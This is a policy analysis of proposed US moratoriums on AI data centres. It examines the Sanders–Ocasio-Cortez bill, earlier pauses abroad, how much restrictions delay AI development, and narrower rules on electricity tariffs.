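Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, criticises the bill in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She says the bill's definition covers sites that develop AI models at scale, plus sites that exceed 20 MW and deliver at least 20 kW to each server rack (the cabinet that holds the computers). Both figures are in the bill, but she leaves out two things that make the definition wider.

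A site qualifies if its owner uses it for "the development or operation" of AI models at scale, which covers both building models and running finished ones. This test has no minimum size. A site also qualifies if it exceeds 20 MW and has either racks that can receive 20 kW or more or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware itself.

The 20 kW threshold picks out AI hardware fairly well. A rack with two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers just exceeds it, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips reaches about six times that level. The table applies both tests to three hypothetical sites.

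| Site | Equipment test | Use test | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 MW cloud centre for banks, air-cooled, 10 kW racks | Fails: large enough, but has neither the racks nor the cooling | Unclear if the banks run AI models there | Uncertain |
| 10 MW site that answers chatbot requests | Fails: too small | Passes | Yes |
| 1,000 MW campus that trains frontier models | Passes | Passes | Yes |

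The bank site's customers may run AI models that check millions of card payments for fraud, and the bill doesn't say whether that is operation "at scale". The site's owner could also make it meet the equipment test by installing denser racks for ordinary work. The bill refers to delivering 20 kW to "a single server rack", so read literally, one such rack would make a 30 MW building an AI data centre. Purser is right that the definition extends to ordinary cloud computing, though it would exclude a large site with lower-power racks and no AI work.

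The chatbot site could hold thousands of AI chips, which is surely "at scale", but a hospital that runs one model on a few servers might not know whether the bill covers it. A minimum number of chips would make this clear.

The bill's definition adds together the capacity of adjacent or connected sites under common ownership or control. This closes the loophole in many local caps that lets developers stay under the limit by splitting a project into smaller sites. Five neighbouring buildings of 19.9 MW each with the same owner would count as one 99.5 MW site.

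### What Congress would have to do to lift the halt

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten the health and well-being of working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics. This includes policies to prevent AI from displacing jobs, and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public.
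- New and upgraded AI data centres don't raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills.
- They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities they affect can approve or reject them.
- No government subsidises their construction, upgrading or operation.
- They create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which are contracts that set the terms of work for a whole construction project.

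One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

Congress could easily ban subsidies. It is much harder to see how any law could ensure that AI displaces no jobs or that a very large data centre does no harm to the environment, so if the bill's conditions are read strictly, the moratorium might never end.

A later Congress could amend or repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions, so the list is best understood as the sponsors' opening demand in a negotiation. But building would stay illegal until Congress passed another law. Measured against the design tests for local rules, the bill has an exit condition but no end date, and developers can't meet the condition themselves.

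### The ban on chip exports

Because a halt in one country gives companies a reason to build in another, the bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI "that destroys the planet".

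The bill's export ban covers semiconductors of every kind and any product that contains them, including network equipment and data storage, if the buyer intends to use them in an AI data centre or otherwise to train or run models at scale. An American company could still sell laptops to an office in France, but it couldn't sell an ordinary network switch to a French AI data centre unless France had comparable laws. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the ban more narrowly, as covering "advanced AI chips and computing hardware".

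The bill doesn't define "comparable" either. A country could have strict rules on AI safety and still fail because it subsidises data centres or doesn't require union labour. Probably no country has all the required rules, so at first the ban would apply to nearly the whole world, including allies. The United States wouldn't meet the standard at that point either. Congress could end the construction halt by meeting the bill's conditions, but the export ban has no clause that ends it.

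### The objections

Purser calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. The plan can fail at either step. She argues that control of nuclear weapons has worked fairly well because weapons programmes need rare materials. But data centres need land, electricity, cooling, fibre and chips, and only the most advanced chips are easy to control. She expects developers to build in countries with weaker environmental standards, as she says they did when Singapore paused construction. The United States would then lose the influence that comes from hosting data centres.

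She also objects to the export ban, arguing that it would use up America's leverage over the chip supply on union rules and environmental standards that other governments have no reason to adopt, and that prolonged controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips.

These two objections partly conflict. Developers can move abroad only if they can get chips there, which the export ban is meant to prevent. If the ban worked, American chip designers could lawfully supply almost no new AI sites anywhere, and the bill would slow compute growth far more than Purser expects. If buyers got around the ban with smuggled or foreign chips, construction would move abroad as she predicts. The bill's effect on compute therefore depends mainly on how well the export ban works, although most of the debate is about data centre construction.

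The second step is weak in either case, because companies could still move existing chips from serving customers to training new models, and researchers could find ways to get more from the same hardware.

Purser also objects that the bill ties unrelated problems together. A legislator who wants the government to test AI models before release might oppose union requirements, and one who wants lower electricity bills might oppose federal approval of AI products. Requiring everything at once makes Congress less likely to do any of it. She would prefer separate measures, including mandatory evaluations of frontier models by a stronger public safety institute, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and better unemployment insurance.

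She thinks Sanders is sincere about AI risk, but argues that local opposition to construction is the main force behind the bill. Her evidence is that his statement began with the environment and electricity prices and mentioned AI safety last. That isn't true of the March announcement, which began by calling the bill a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The list of conditions is better evidence for her view, since five of the seven are about data centres and only one is about the safety of AI products.

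The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, calls the moratorium a "sledgehammer" that would delay useful technology without solving the problems people complain about. It would rather reform energy policy so that supply can grow. Its more distinctive objection is that a federal halt would be an extraordinary intrusion into decisions about individual plots of land, and might set a precedent for other kinds of building. In its view, communities know their own trade-offs best, and some want the tax revenue. Local officials in Jay, Maine, supported a data centre at the old paper mill, and the federal bill would have overruled them, at least until Congress lifted the halt.

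Opponents of data centres make a version of the same argument. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, by a writer from rural North Carolina, supports a moratorium but objects to its sponsors' justification. Rural conservatives have joined the movement because they believe that the people who live with a decision should make it. A bill about climate justice and redistributing wealth could make them feel that the cause isn't theirs. The bill does include a local veto, but only as one condition for lifting the federal halt.

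Local control works less well when a data centre's harms extend beyond the town. A town can weigh noise against tax revenue for its own residents, but it doesn't represent customers of the same utility 50 miles away, and its vote doesn't resolve the risks of a frontier model.

### The case for a national halt

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* starts from those costs. A data centre that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills throughout the utility's region. If a town refuses a project, the developer can try a neighbouring town with weaker protections. AI Now's example is a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water. A town that refuses may get the pollution without the tax revenue, so each town has a reason to accept a project it would rather nobody built,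 and only a national rule removes that pressure.

This is a good argument for national rules, but it doesn't by itself justify a national pause. Minimum standards for pollution and for who pays for power lines would also stop developers from shopping around for weaker rules. Supporters of a pause also have to argue that Congress won't pass such standards while construction continues, or that too many sites will be finished before it does. Both are plausible. Ocasio-Cortez blames the harms she lists on the lack of federal legislation, and a construction halt would give the industry a strong reason to want some.

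AI Now lists the Sanders bill as a strong example, although the bill lacks an end date and a promise not to override stricter state and local rules. AI Now calls for a "time-bound" moratorium and wants any federal rules to include that promise.

A different defence accepts that the bill won't pass. Legislators introduce messaging bills to state a position, with little prospect of enacting them. When this one appeared, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). A reader who replied to Purser's article in Asterisk argued that such a bill can still build a coalition, because people worried about their water or jobs may listen to a warning about AI risk from someone who takes those worries seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, which unites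 libertarians and socialists who agree on little else.

### Which objections matter for a messaging bill

Several of the objections matter only if the bill, which is still in committee, becomes law. They include the loose definition that could block a bank's data centre, the loss of chip orders and building permits, the missing penalties and end date, construction moving abroad, and Cato's complaint about federal power over land. Legislators could also fix much of the drafting if the bill ever came close to a vote.

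The New Republic's objection applies mainly if the bill is meant to persuade people, because then it matters a great deal whether rural Republicans feel included. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary on a trading site, Heffernan (2026) counted 20 House co-sponsors by November, all Democrats. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for his own moratorium that month, so not all Republicans have rejected the idea.

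Bundling arguments weakens a law by giving opponents more reasons to vote no, but it may help the message by introducing people who care about electricity bills to the other arguments. Those people may also come to treat AI risk and local construction as the same issue, and consider both settled once the project near them is cancelled. Purser makes a related point that the moratorium bill's effect on the reputation of AI safety is unpredictable.

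A messaging bill can also have material effects. After the November elections, fear of new restrictions, including construction pauses, contributed to a large sell-off of AI-related shares, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. State legislators may also copy the bill's text, in which case the errors in its definition will matter.

### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

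The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee. The House version went to Energy and Commerce and to Foreign Affairs, and by the end of August neither House committee had acted on it, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions expire when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to introduce the bill again.

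The bill will have new supporters in the next Congress. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026) reports that several House Democrats and two newly elected ones, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, called for its passage outside the Capitol on 17 November. One of the speakers, Jim McGovern, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor.

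Frank Pallone, who may become chair of Energy and Commerce, endorsed a national moratorium in June. A month later he told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, with a moratorium as the threat if that failed. He therefore treats the bill as a bargaining tool. The party's leaders were less supportive: in July Senator Chuck Schumer said Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers'", and the House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not endorsed a moratorium.

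Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass the bill in the House if nearly all of them support it. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump, who wants more data centres, could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, at least 31 more representatives and 11 more senators than the Democrats have. A moratorium is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029 unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds.

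Even a much milder House bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has failed in the Senate. It would leave the final decision on grid costs to state regulators. Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* reports that Schumer had called the bill a "fraud".

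Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act on data centres before they lose their majority. His earlier bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the GRID Act, would require data centres to have their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). That could limit construction in practice, because developers who couldn't secure their own supply would be unable to build. It might also lead to more gas turbines, which are among the worst parts of a data centre to live near.

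Other Democrats want to restrict data centres on federal land but not on private land. Representative Maxine Dexter introduced the November bill to do this. House Republicans blocked a similar bill from Rashida Tlaib, who plans to revive it, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Catherine Cortez Masto, who will lead the Senate's energy committee, is also working on legislation.

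In September Sanders also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Heffernan describes it, the bill would forbid anyone to train or modify an AI system that took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations to train, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and people at AI companies who recklessly broke the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill doesn't depend on either of Purser's two bounces, because it regulates training itself, and unlike the moratorium it has penalties. By early November it had 12 House co-sponsors, compared with the moratorium's 20.

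## Do restrictions slow AI development or move it elsewhere?

A restriction slows AI development only if companies can't get the same computing capacity somewhere else in time. Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam restricted data centres years before the American movement took off, so there has been enough time to see where the developers went.

### Three earlier pauses

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped releasing land for new data centres. The country has little land and generates almost all its electricity from imported gas, and by 2020 data centres were using about 7% of that electricity. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but then made companies compete for limited capacity. Applicants had to keep a site's total power use within 1.3 times what its computers used. In 2023 four winners shared about 80 MW, roughly the capacity of two average US data centres, and in 2024 the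 government promised at least 300 MW more.

Meanwhile, developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. Johor had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021 and well over 1,000 MW by 2024, counting sites under construction or firmly planned. Much of that growth came after the pause had officially ended, while Singapore was still rationing capacity. Cheap land and the worldwide AI boom would have brought some of this growth to Johor anyway.

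In Dublin the problem was the grid. Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, and most of them were around the capital. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to judge each new application by the site's location and whether it could supply its own power or cut its demand when electricity was short. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, indicated that Dublin was unlikely to have grid capacity for more data centres before 2028.

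The Irish restriction didn't affect developers that already had connection contracts, and they kept building. By 2024 data centres used 22% of the country's electricity, a much larger share than when the restriction began. Developers without contracts looked at sites elsewhere in Ireland or sought gas connections to generate their own power, and Amazon and Microsoft reportedly considered moving some projects to London, Frankfurt and Madrid. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the restriction with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage to match its demand, on site or nearby, and must eventually get 80% of its annual electricity from new Irish renewable sources.

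Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres in July 2019, because the industry was taking land and grid capacity faster than they could plan for it. They began accepting them again in 2020, with designated zones, a cap on growth and stricter efficiency standards. Large developers were already choosing more rural parts of the country. Meta picked Zeewolde, about 50 kilometres east of Amsterdam, for what would have been the largest data centre in the Netherlands. The plan caused a national row, Meta dropped it in 2022, and the government then restricted hyperscale sites across most of the country.

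Development moved most easily from Singapore, because Johor was nearby and had land and power available. In the Netherlands, displacement prompted a second, much wider restriction. All three cities mainly hosted ordinary cloud data centres. Sites for training AI models have less need to be near users, so they should be easier to move if the new location has enough electricity.

### What the American tallies count

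The most widely quoted US figure comes from Data Center Watch, the tracker that also counts opposition groups. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). The second quarter was quieter. The 45 projects in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) include delayed ones, despite the headline.

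Data Center Watch's public summary for early 2026 doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, which may still open. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed over two years. If the same proportions applied in early 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed $93 billion. The blocked share may be higher now, because opponents have become better organised and more governments have adopted bans.

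Other trackers count only projects that have stopped. The research firm Relae found 16, worth $64 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, but this must be a mistake for $271 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which uses public records and financial information, finds nearly that amount for 2026 alone.

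Dollar totals depend heavily on a few very large projects. The $100 billion Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia ended when the developer QTS withdrew its final appeal, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026). That project alone is worth more than everything Data Center Watch counted in the second quarter. The totals also cover spending that developers would have spread over many years, so it is misleading to compare them with the $745 billion that the largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026.

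The investment research firm Bernstein instead measures the electrical capacity of "stranded" projects in North America, meaning those held up by local opposition. Stranded capacity rose from 0.9 GW in April 2025 to 32.4 GW a year later, or from 1% to 11% of all planned capacity (Dillard, 2026, *数据中心项目管道*). By June 2026 it had reached 38 GW. Live in the Future calls this the largest physical constraint on AI construction and says it is 2.5 times the capacity of all operating US data centres.

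That comparison is between planned and finished projects. Developers had 338 GW in the pipeline by June, which would take about 12 years to build at the current pace, and many of those projects will never be built. Bernstein considers only about 35% of planned sites realistic, according to CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), a Russian report based on the Financial Times. If the same share applies to stranded projects, opposition has held up about 13 GW that companies would otherwise have built. In the year that stranded capacity grew to 32.4 GW, capacity under construction rose from 21 GW to 59 GW.

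Neither Data Center Watch's public figures nor Bernstein's show how many projects later won approval or moved. Live in the Future acknowledges that Bernstein's number doesn't separate abandoned projects from relocated ones. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports that opposition has halted or delayed more than a quarter of the state's over 90 planned projects. In the same article, a Pennsylvania resident says the developers of one rejected project are still pursuing it and have offered households $10,000 each for their support.

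A company can also make up for a lost project by adding others rather than relocating it. Amazon withdrew its application for a 1.1 GW campus in Louisa County, Virginia, after residents objected to its water use and the loss of farmland, according to Latitude Media's *Early stage data centers are driving up US power demand forecasts*. In April 2026, Amazon added 5.2 GW of other projects to its North American pipeline. A tracker would correctly record the Louisa campus as cancelled, even though Amazon's total planned capacity kept growing.

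### How long would a one-year ban delay AI?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the estimate, says it already assumes that nobody rebuilds the blocked data centres elsewhere. He doesn't show the working, but a simple calculation shows what assumptions would produce such a short delay.

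Suppose a state would have hosted 1% of the computing capacity that AI companies add in a year. If it hosts none and nobody builds that capacity elsewhere, the companies add 1% less that year. At their usual pace, they need another 1% of a year to catch up, so the delay in computing capacity is about 88 hours.

The delay in AI progress should be shorter. Companies may put some of the missing chips in other buildings, and part of AI progress comes from better algorithms, not from more compute. Including both gives:

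delay = 8,760 hours × state's share of new capacity × share not replaced elsewhere × dependence of progress on new compute

The last factor is the hardest to estimate. It would be zero if researchers could progress just as fast without any new computers, and 100% if progress slowed in proportion to compute. 50% is reasonable, but only as a starting point. Better algorithms matter a great deal, but researchers need computers to find and test them.

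If none of the blocked capacity is replaced and AI progress depends 50% on new compute, Narayanan's estimate of a 5 to 10 hour delay implies a state with only 0.1% to 0.2% of new capacity. An average state would have 2%. For a ban there to cause such a short delay, progress would have to depend only 3% to 6% on new compute, which is hard to reconcile with how much AI companies spend on it. The estimate therefore fits a state where companies are building almost nothing, or a calculation that counts only the small part of new capacity used to develop models.

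On one count, developers have planned about 9.8 GW of data centres in New York and 98.6 GW in Texas. Bernstein counts 66 GW in Texas, or 23% of its North American pipeline. If New York's share is a tenth of Texas's, as in the first count, it is about 2.3%. The five states with the most planned capacity in Bernstein's count (Texas, Virginia, Georgia, Ohio and Utah) together have 55%. The table applies the formula to these shares and varies the other two assumptions.

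| One-year halt in | Share of new capacity | Not replaced elsewhere | Dependence on compute | Delay to AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state with very little construction | 0.2% | 100% | 50% | 9 hours |
| New York | 2.3% | 100% | 50% | 4 days |
| New York | 2.3% | 20% | 50% | 20 hours |
| New York | 2.3% | 20% | 25% | 10 hours |
| Texas | 23% | 100% | 100% | 12 weeks |
| Texas | 23% | 100% | 50% | 6 weeks |
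| Texas | 23% | 20% | 50% | 8 days |
| The five largest states | 55% | 50% | 50% | 7 weeks |
| All of North America | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6 months |

New York's pause on environmental permits probably delays AI development by between a few hours and a few days. The state's share of actual construction may be below 2.3%, because New York hasn't been among the most active markets for hyperscale data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium*. The pause also exempts sites below 50 MW.

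A long, complete halt in Texas would matter more. Texan plans are often speculative, and the research firm BNEF could verify locations for only 1.8 GW of about 12 GW of new early-stage capacity. But the state's share of actual construction is at least as high as its share of plans. In April 2026, North American construction grew by 6.5 GW, of which about 2 GW (31%) was in Texas. Governor Abbott's pause on grid connections is narrower than the halt in the table, because it may not stop a developer that generates all its own power.

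The formula leaves out timing. A typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a ban on new permits has most of its effect on AI companies a year or two later. The table also assumes that AI companies can build only in North America, which exaggerates the delay if they have good sites abroad.

### When a blocked site is hard to replace

Companies can replace more of the blocked capacity when they are short of chips than when they are short of buildings with power. If chips are scarce and there are plenty of powered buildings, a company can send the chips meant for New York to Ohio and lose almost no capacity. But if chips are plentiful and powered buildings are scarce, the company has no other site for the chips, and most of the blocked capacity is lost until one opens.

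There is evidence of both shortages. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked ready buildings with power. By October 2026 CNews was also reporting a shortage of memory, which every AI server needs.

Power is the harder shortage to fix because developers can wait years to receive the electricity they request, a delay the industry calls time to power. In some parts of North America, a large new customer waits five to seven years for a grid connection, according to an energy executive quoted by S&P Global. A developer that abandons a site may lose its place in the queue and have to start again elsewhere, so it may do better to wait if the restriction lasts only a year.

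Developers can avoid the grid connection queue by generating power on site. Projects that do this can switch on in about 18 months on average, according to Dillard, and they account for 39% of the North American project pipeline but only 4% of operating capacity. As they become more common, a blocked developer can more easily build wherever it finds cheap land and a gas pipeline, and people near the new site will probably live beside gas turbines as well as a data centre.

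Power shortages also reduce the effect of a ban in one respect, because a state can't delay a project that was going to be late anyway. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could face delays. Up to 11 GW of that capacity showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the US capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, according to Dagens PS' *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Local opposition, slow grid connections and equipment shortages each cause some of these delays. The wait for high-voltage transformers is 80 to 100 weeks, according to Live in the Future.

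Moving data centres elsewhere gets harder as more governments restrict them. Economists often assume that developers will cross a state line, and Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* argues that if one state doesn't build data centres, another will. This describes a ban in one state well, but Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania and Texas, as well as New York, have added obstacles, and Foley & Lardner lists five other states considering restrictions.

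Displacement can create new restrictions, as it did in the Netherlands. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month one after developers approached nearby towns. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives both as examples of governments acting before they receive a proposal of their own. A developer looking for a second site may find that the next few towns it considers have already adopted moratoriums.

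The table allows for this by assuming that companies would replace only half of the capacity lost in the five largest states, compared with 80% in a single state. The delay would then be seven weeks, instead of under three weeks with 80% replaced. The number of states that act at once therefore matters more than how strict any one of them is.

Delay itself is also expensive. At Live in the Future's rough rates, a 100 MW data centre costs $800 million to $1.2 billion and earns $100 million to $200 million a year in rent. A developer delayed by a year after buying the equipment loses that year's rent and still has to pay interest. If it misses its opening date, the customer may be able to cancel the contract.

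Dagens PS reports that American banks and asset managers now examine local support and official permits before they finance a data centre. If they charge more for every project that might meet opposition, a restriction in one county raises borrowing costs in counties without one. The effect is probably greatest on the newer cloud companies that borrow to build, and much smaller on Amazon or Google. It is hard to measure because interest rates and doubts about AI companies' revenue were making finance more expensive at the same time. CNews reports that the market value of the cloud company CoreWeave fell by almost 25% within a week in October, but many things other than local opposition could explain the fall.

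Halting work at one frontier training campus could slow AI development more than a ban in an average state. Masley estimates that frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no restriction that has blocked one. If a court closed one of them just before a major training run, the owner would struggle to find another site with as many chips close together, and its next model could be months late. The industry's best model would be delayed by less. If a competitor were three months behind the owner, that delay would be about three months at most.

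Local opponents have few ways to cause such a halt. Most restrictions apply only to new approvals, and many of the largest training sites are already operating or under construction. A lawsuit over the gas turbines at an existing site would threaten its operation more directly than a moratorium would.

### Where the computing goes instead

Masley thinks state restrictions mostly move data centres elsewhere, and that those that do reduce computing capacity limit the use of AI models rather than their training. Many proposed data centres would run finished models for customers, whereas training is concentrated on a few campuses, often far from local opponents. A shortage of new sites would make AI slower and more expensive for the public while companies continued to build more capable models. Masley considers this a bad trade-off for safety, partly because people would have less direct experience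 of what the models can do.

Existing data centres make this outcome more likely because a moratorium on construction leaves them running. Companies can upgrade the chips in them or move chips from serving customers to research. A company that believes its future depends on having the best model will protect its training runs.

But companies can't protect training indefinitely, because turning away paying users leaves them less revenue to spend on their next model, and their investors may object. Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* (2026) describes how a slower pipeline of data centres could limit the computing power companies need to improve both models and products, and lead investors to question the borrowing behind the boom. Masley is probably right about the first months of a shortage, but one that lasted for years would hurt both training and services for customers.

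Since the November elections, OpenAI has joined construction unions in a lobbying alliance whose aims include preventing moratoriums. It would have less reason to do this if it could cheaply replace every site it lost. This weakens Masley's view that companies aren't very worried about local opposition. He argues that they usually go elsewhere instead of fighting it, and spend little of their revenue on countering it.

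Some of the displaced computing will go abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises democratic countries that struggle to attract AI data centres to clear permit backlogs and grid queues and to fast-track reviews. Countries that take this advice will be more attractive to developers that American towns have turned away. Singapore's experience suggests that when one country restricts data centres, a neighbour can build a large data centre industry within a few years. Export controls on AI chips could limit such a shift, and the federal moratorium bill would tighten them drastically.

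Moving data centres abroad doesn't necessarily slow AI development, but it changes who can supervise it. Masley points out that it would let AI companies do more outside the US government's reach. He also argues that a few gigantic campuses are easy to find, and that pressure to spread computing across smaller buildings would make it harder to know where companies are training frontier models. Caps of 25 MW create that pressure, although for now a developer can more easily find one town that accepts a large campus than forty that accept small buildings.

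Development could also speed up suddenly when a pause ends. During the pause, a developer can finish its designs, buy land and order transformers, and by the time it is allowed to build, better chips are available. A 100 MW site that opens a year late with newer chips could do more computing than the one planned, which would make up for part of the delay. If hundreds of sites opened together after a national pause, companies would have much more compute within a few months, and less time to study each new model before the next one arrived.

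A one-year halt in a state like New York is too small to cause such a jump, since it holds back only about 2% of a year's additions. A national halt could cause one, but chip supply would limit it. Chipmakers would probably sell abroad or cut production during the pause, so American companies would need time to rebuild their supply unless they had stockpiled chips.

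## Which rules answer the complaints without a general halt?

A moratorium stops every large data centre in its area, including any that would be quiet, use little water and cover their own costs. Most complaints about data centres could instead be addressed by narrower rules that limit the harm and let projects that comply go ahead.

| Complaint | Rule aimed at it | Who can adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
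| Higher household electricity bills | Separate tariff with a minimum payment; developer pays for grid upgrades | State utility commission, federal regulators |
| Water use | Limit on daily withdrawals | Town, water utility or state |
| Noise | Decibel limit at the property line | Town or county |
| Exhaust from turbines and generators | Emission limits in the air permit | Usually the state |
| Secrecy | Disclosure before the vote | Town, county or state |
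| Tax breaks | Repeal of the exemption | Mostly the state legislature |
| Little benefit to neighbours | Binding community agreement | Town and developer |
| Harm from AI models | Duties on the companies that develop them | State or national legislature |

### Who pays when a data centre uses half its power

A tariff is a utility's schedule of prices and conditions for one class of customer. Under an ordinary tariff, the utility recovers much of the cost of its lines and power plants through charges that rise with use, so it loses little money if one household uses less than expected. But a single data centre can need as much new equipment as a city, and the utility has to pay for that equipment even if the data centre never uses it.

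In an invented example, a developer asks for 500 MW, and the utility borrows $1 billion to build the substations, lines and generation to supply it. Repaying the loan with interest costs about $100 million a year for 15 years. The utility plans to recover this by charging the data centre $200,000 a year for each megawatt it uses, but the data centre opens and uses only 250 MW. The table shows who pays the $100 million if the utility has a million other customers and regulators let it pass on the shortfall.

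| Contract | Data centre pays | Other customers pay | Cost to each of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum payment | $50 million | $50 million | $50 a year |
| Minimum of 80% of the power requested | $80 million | $20 million | $20 a year |
| Minimum of 100% | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The minimum payment also discourages developers from asking for more power than they need, so the utility may not have to build as much. Overestimating costs the developer in the example $30 million a year with an 80% minimum, compared with nothing if there is no minimum.

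A minimum payment doesn't protect the utility if the customer leaves or can't pay. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility still owes $100 million a year for another ten years, and the company that signed the contract may own nothing except the empty building. Utilities can protect themselves with a long contract, an exit fee and a deposit or bank guarantee that the developer provides before construction starts.

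Higher rates for data centres don't necessarily save households much. In Oregon, one power company raised data centres' bills by 30% and cut residential costs by 1.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*. The residential cut saves about $2 on a monthly bill of $150.

### How Congress made the principle binding

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), which passed the House almost unanimously that September, would have encouraged every state to charge data centres in this way. It would have amended a 1978 utility law to add a standard that a large customer's rates should recover "the full, incremental cost" of any upgrade to generation, transmission or distribution that it needs. An earlier version could apply to any project that drew 100 MW or more, but the committee narrowed it to data centres, according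 to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Google and Microsoft supported the bill.

The House bill would only have required state regulators to consider the standard. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote and proposed his own GRID Savings Act, which a Republican then blocked. On 30 September the House bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to advance. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless" and said that no company would have to comply. He was right that the bill itself imposed no requirements on companies, but some states would probably have adopted the standard after considering it.

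Congress passed a binding rule soon afterwards in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a much larger bill on permits for energy projects. Senators released the text, which Heinrich helped write, on the day of the failed vote. The Senate passed the bill in November by 62 votes to 33, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

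According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the data centre provisions in the September text apply to data centres that need 20 MW or more, counting later phases and other sites under the same ownership. A utility can't pass on to other customers any cost it incurs only because the data centre connected. The utility has to obtain financial guarantees before it builds, and the data centre has to keep paying if it leaves early. Under these rules, households in the invented example would owe nothing.

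That text also lets states go further. A state can charge data centres more than they cost to serve and use the surplus to cut other customers' bills. It can require data centres to bring their own generation, or to accept limits on when they draw power. It can also award scarce grid capacity to the projects that offer other customers the most.

But the protection covers only data centres that connect after the law takes effect. A separate part of the law, on charges for the high-voltage transmission system, depends on new federal rules. The September text gives the federal energy regulator, FERC, up to about two and a half years, or until around May 2029, to finish them.

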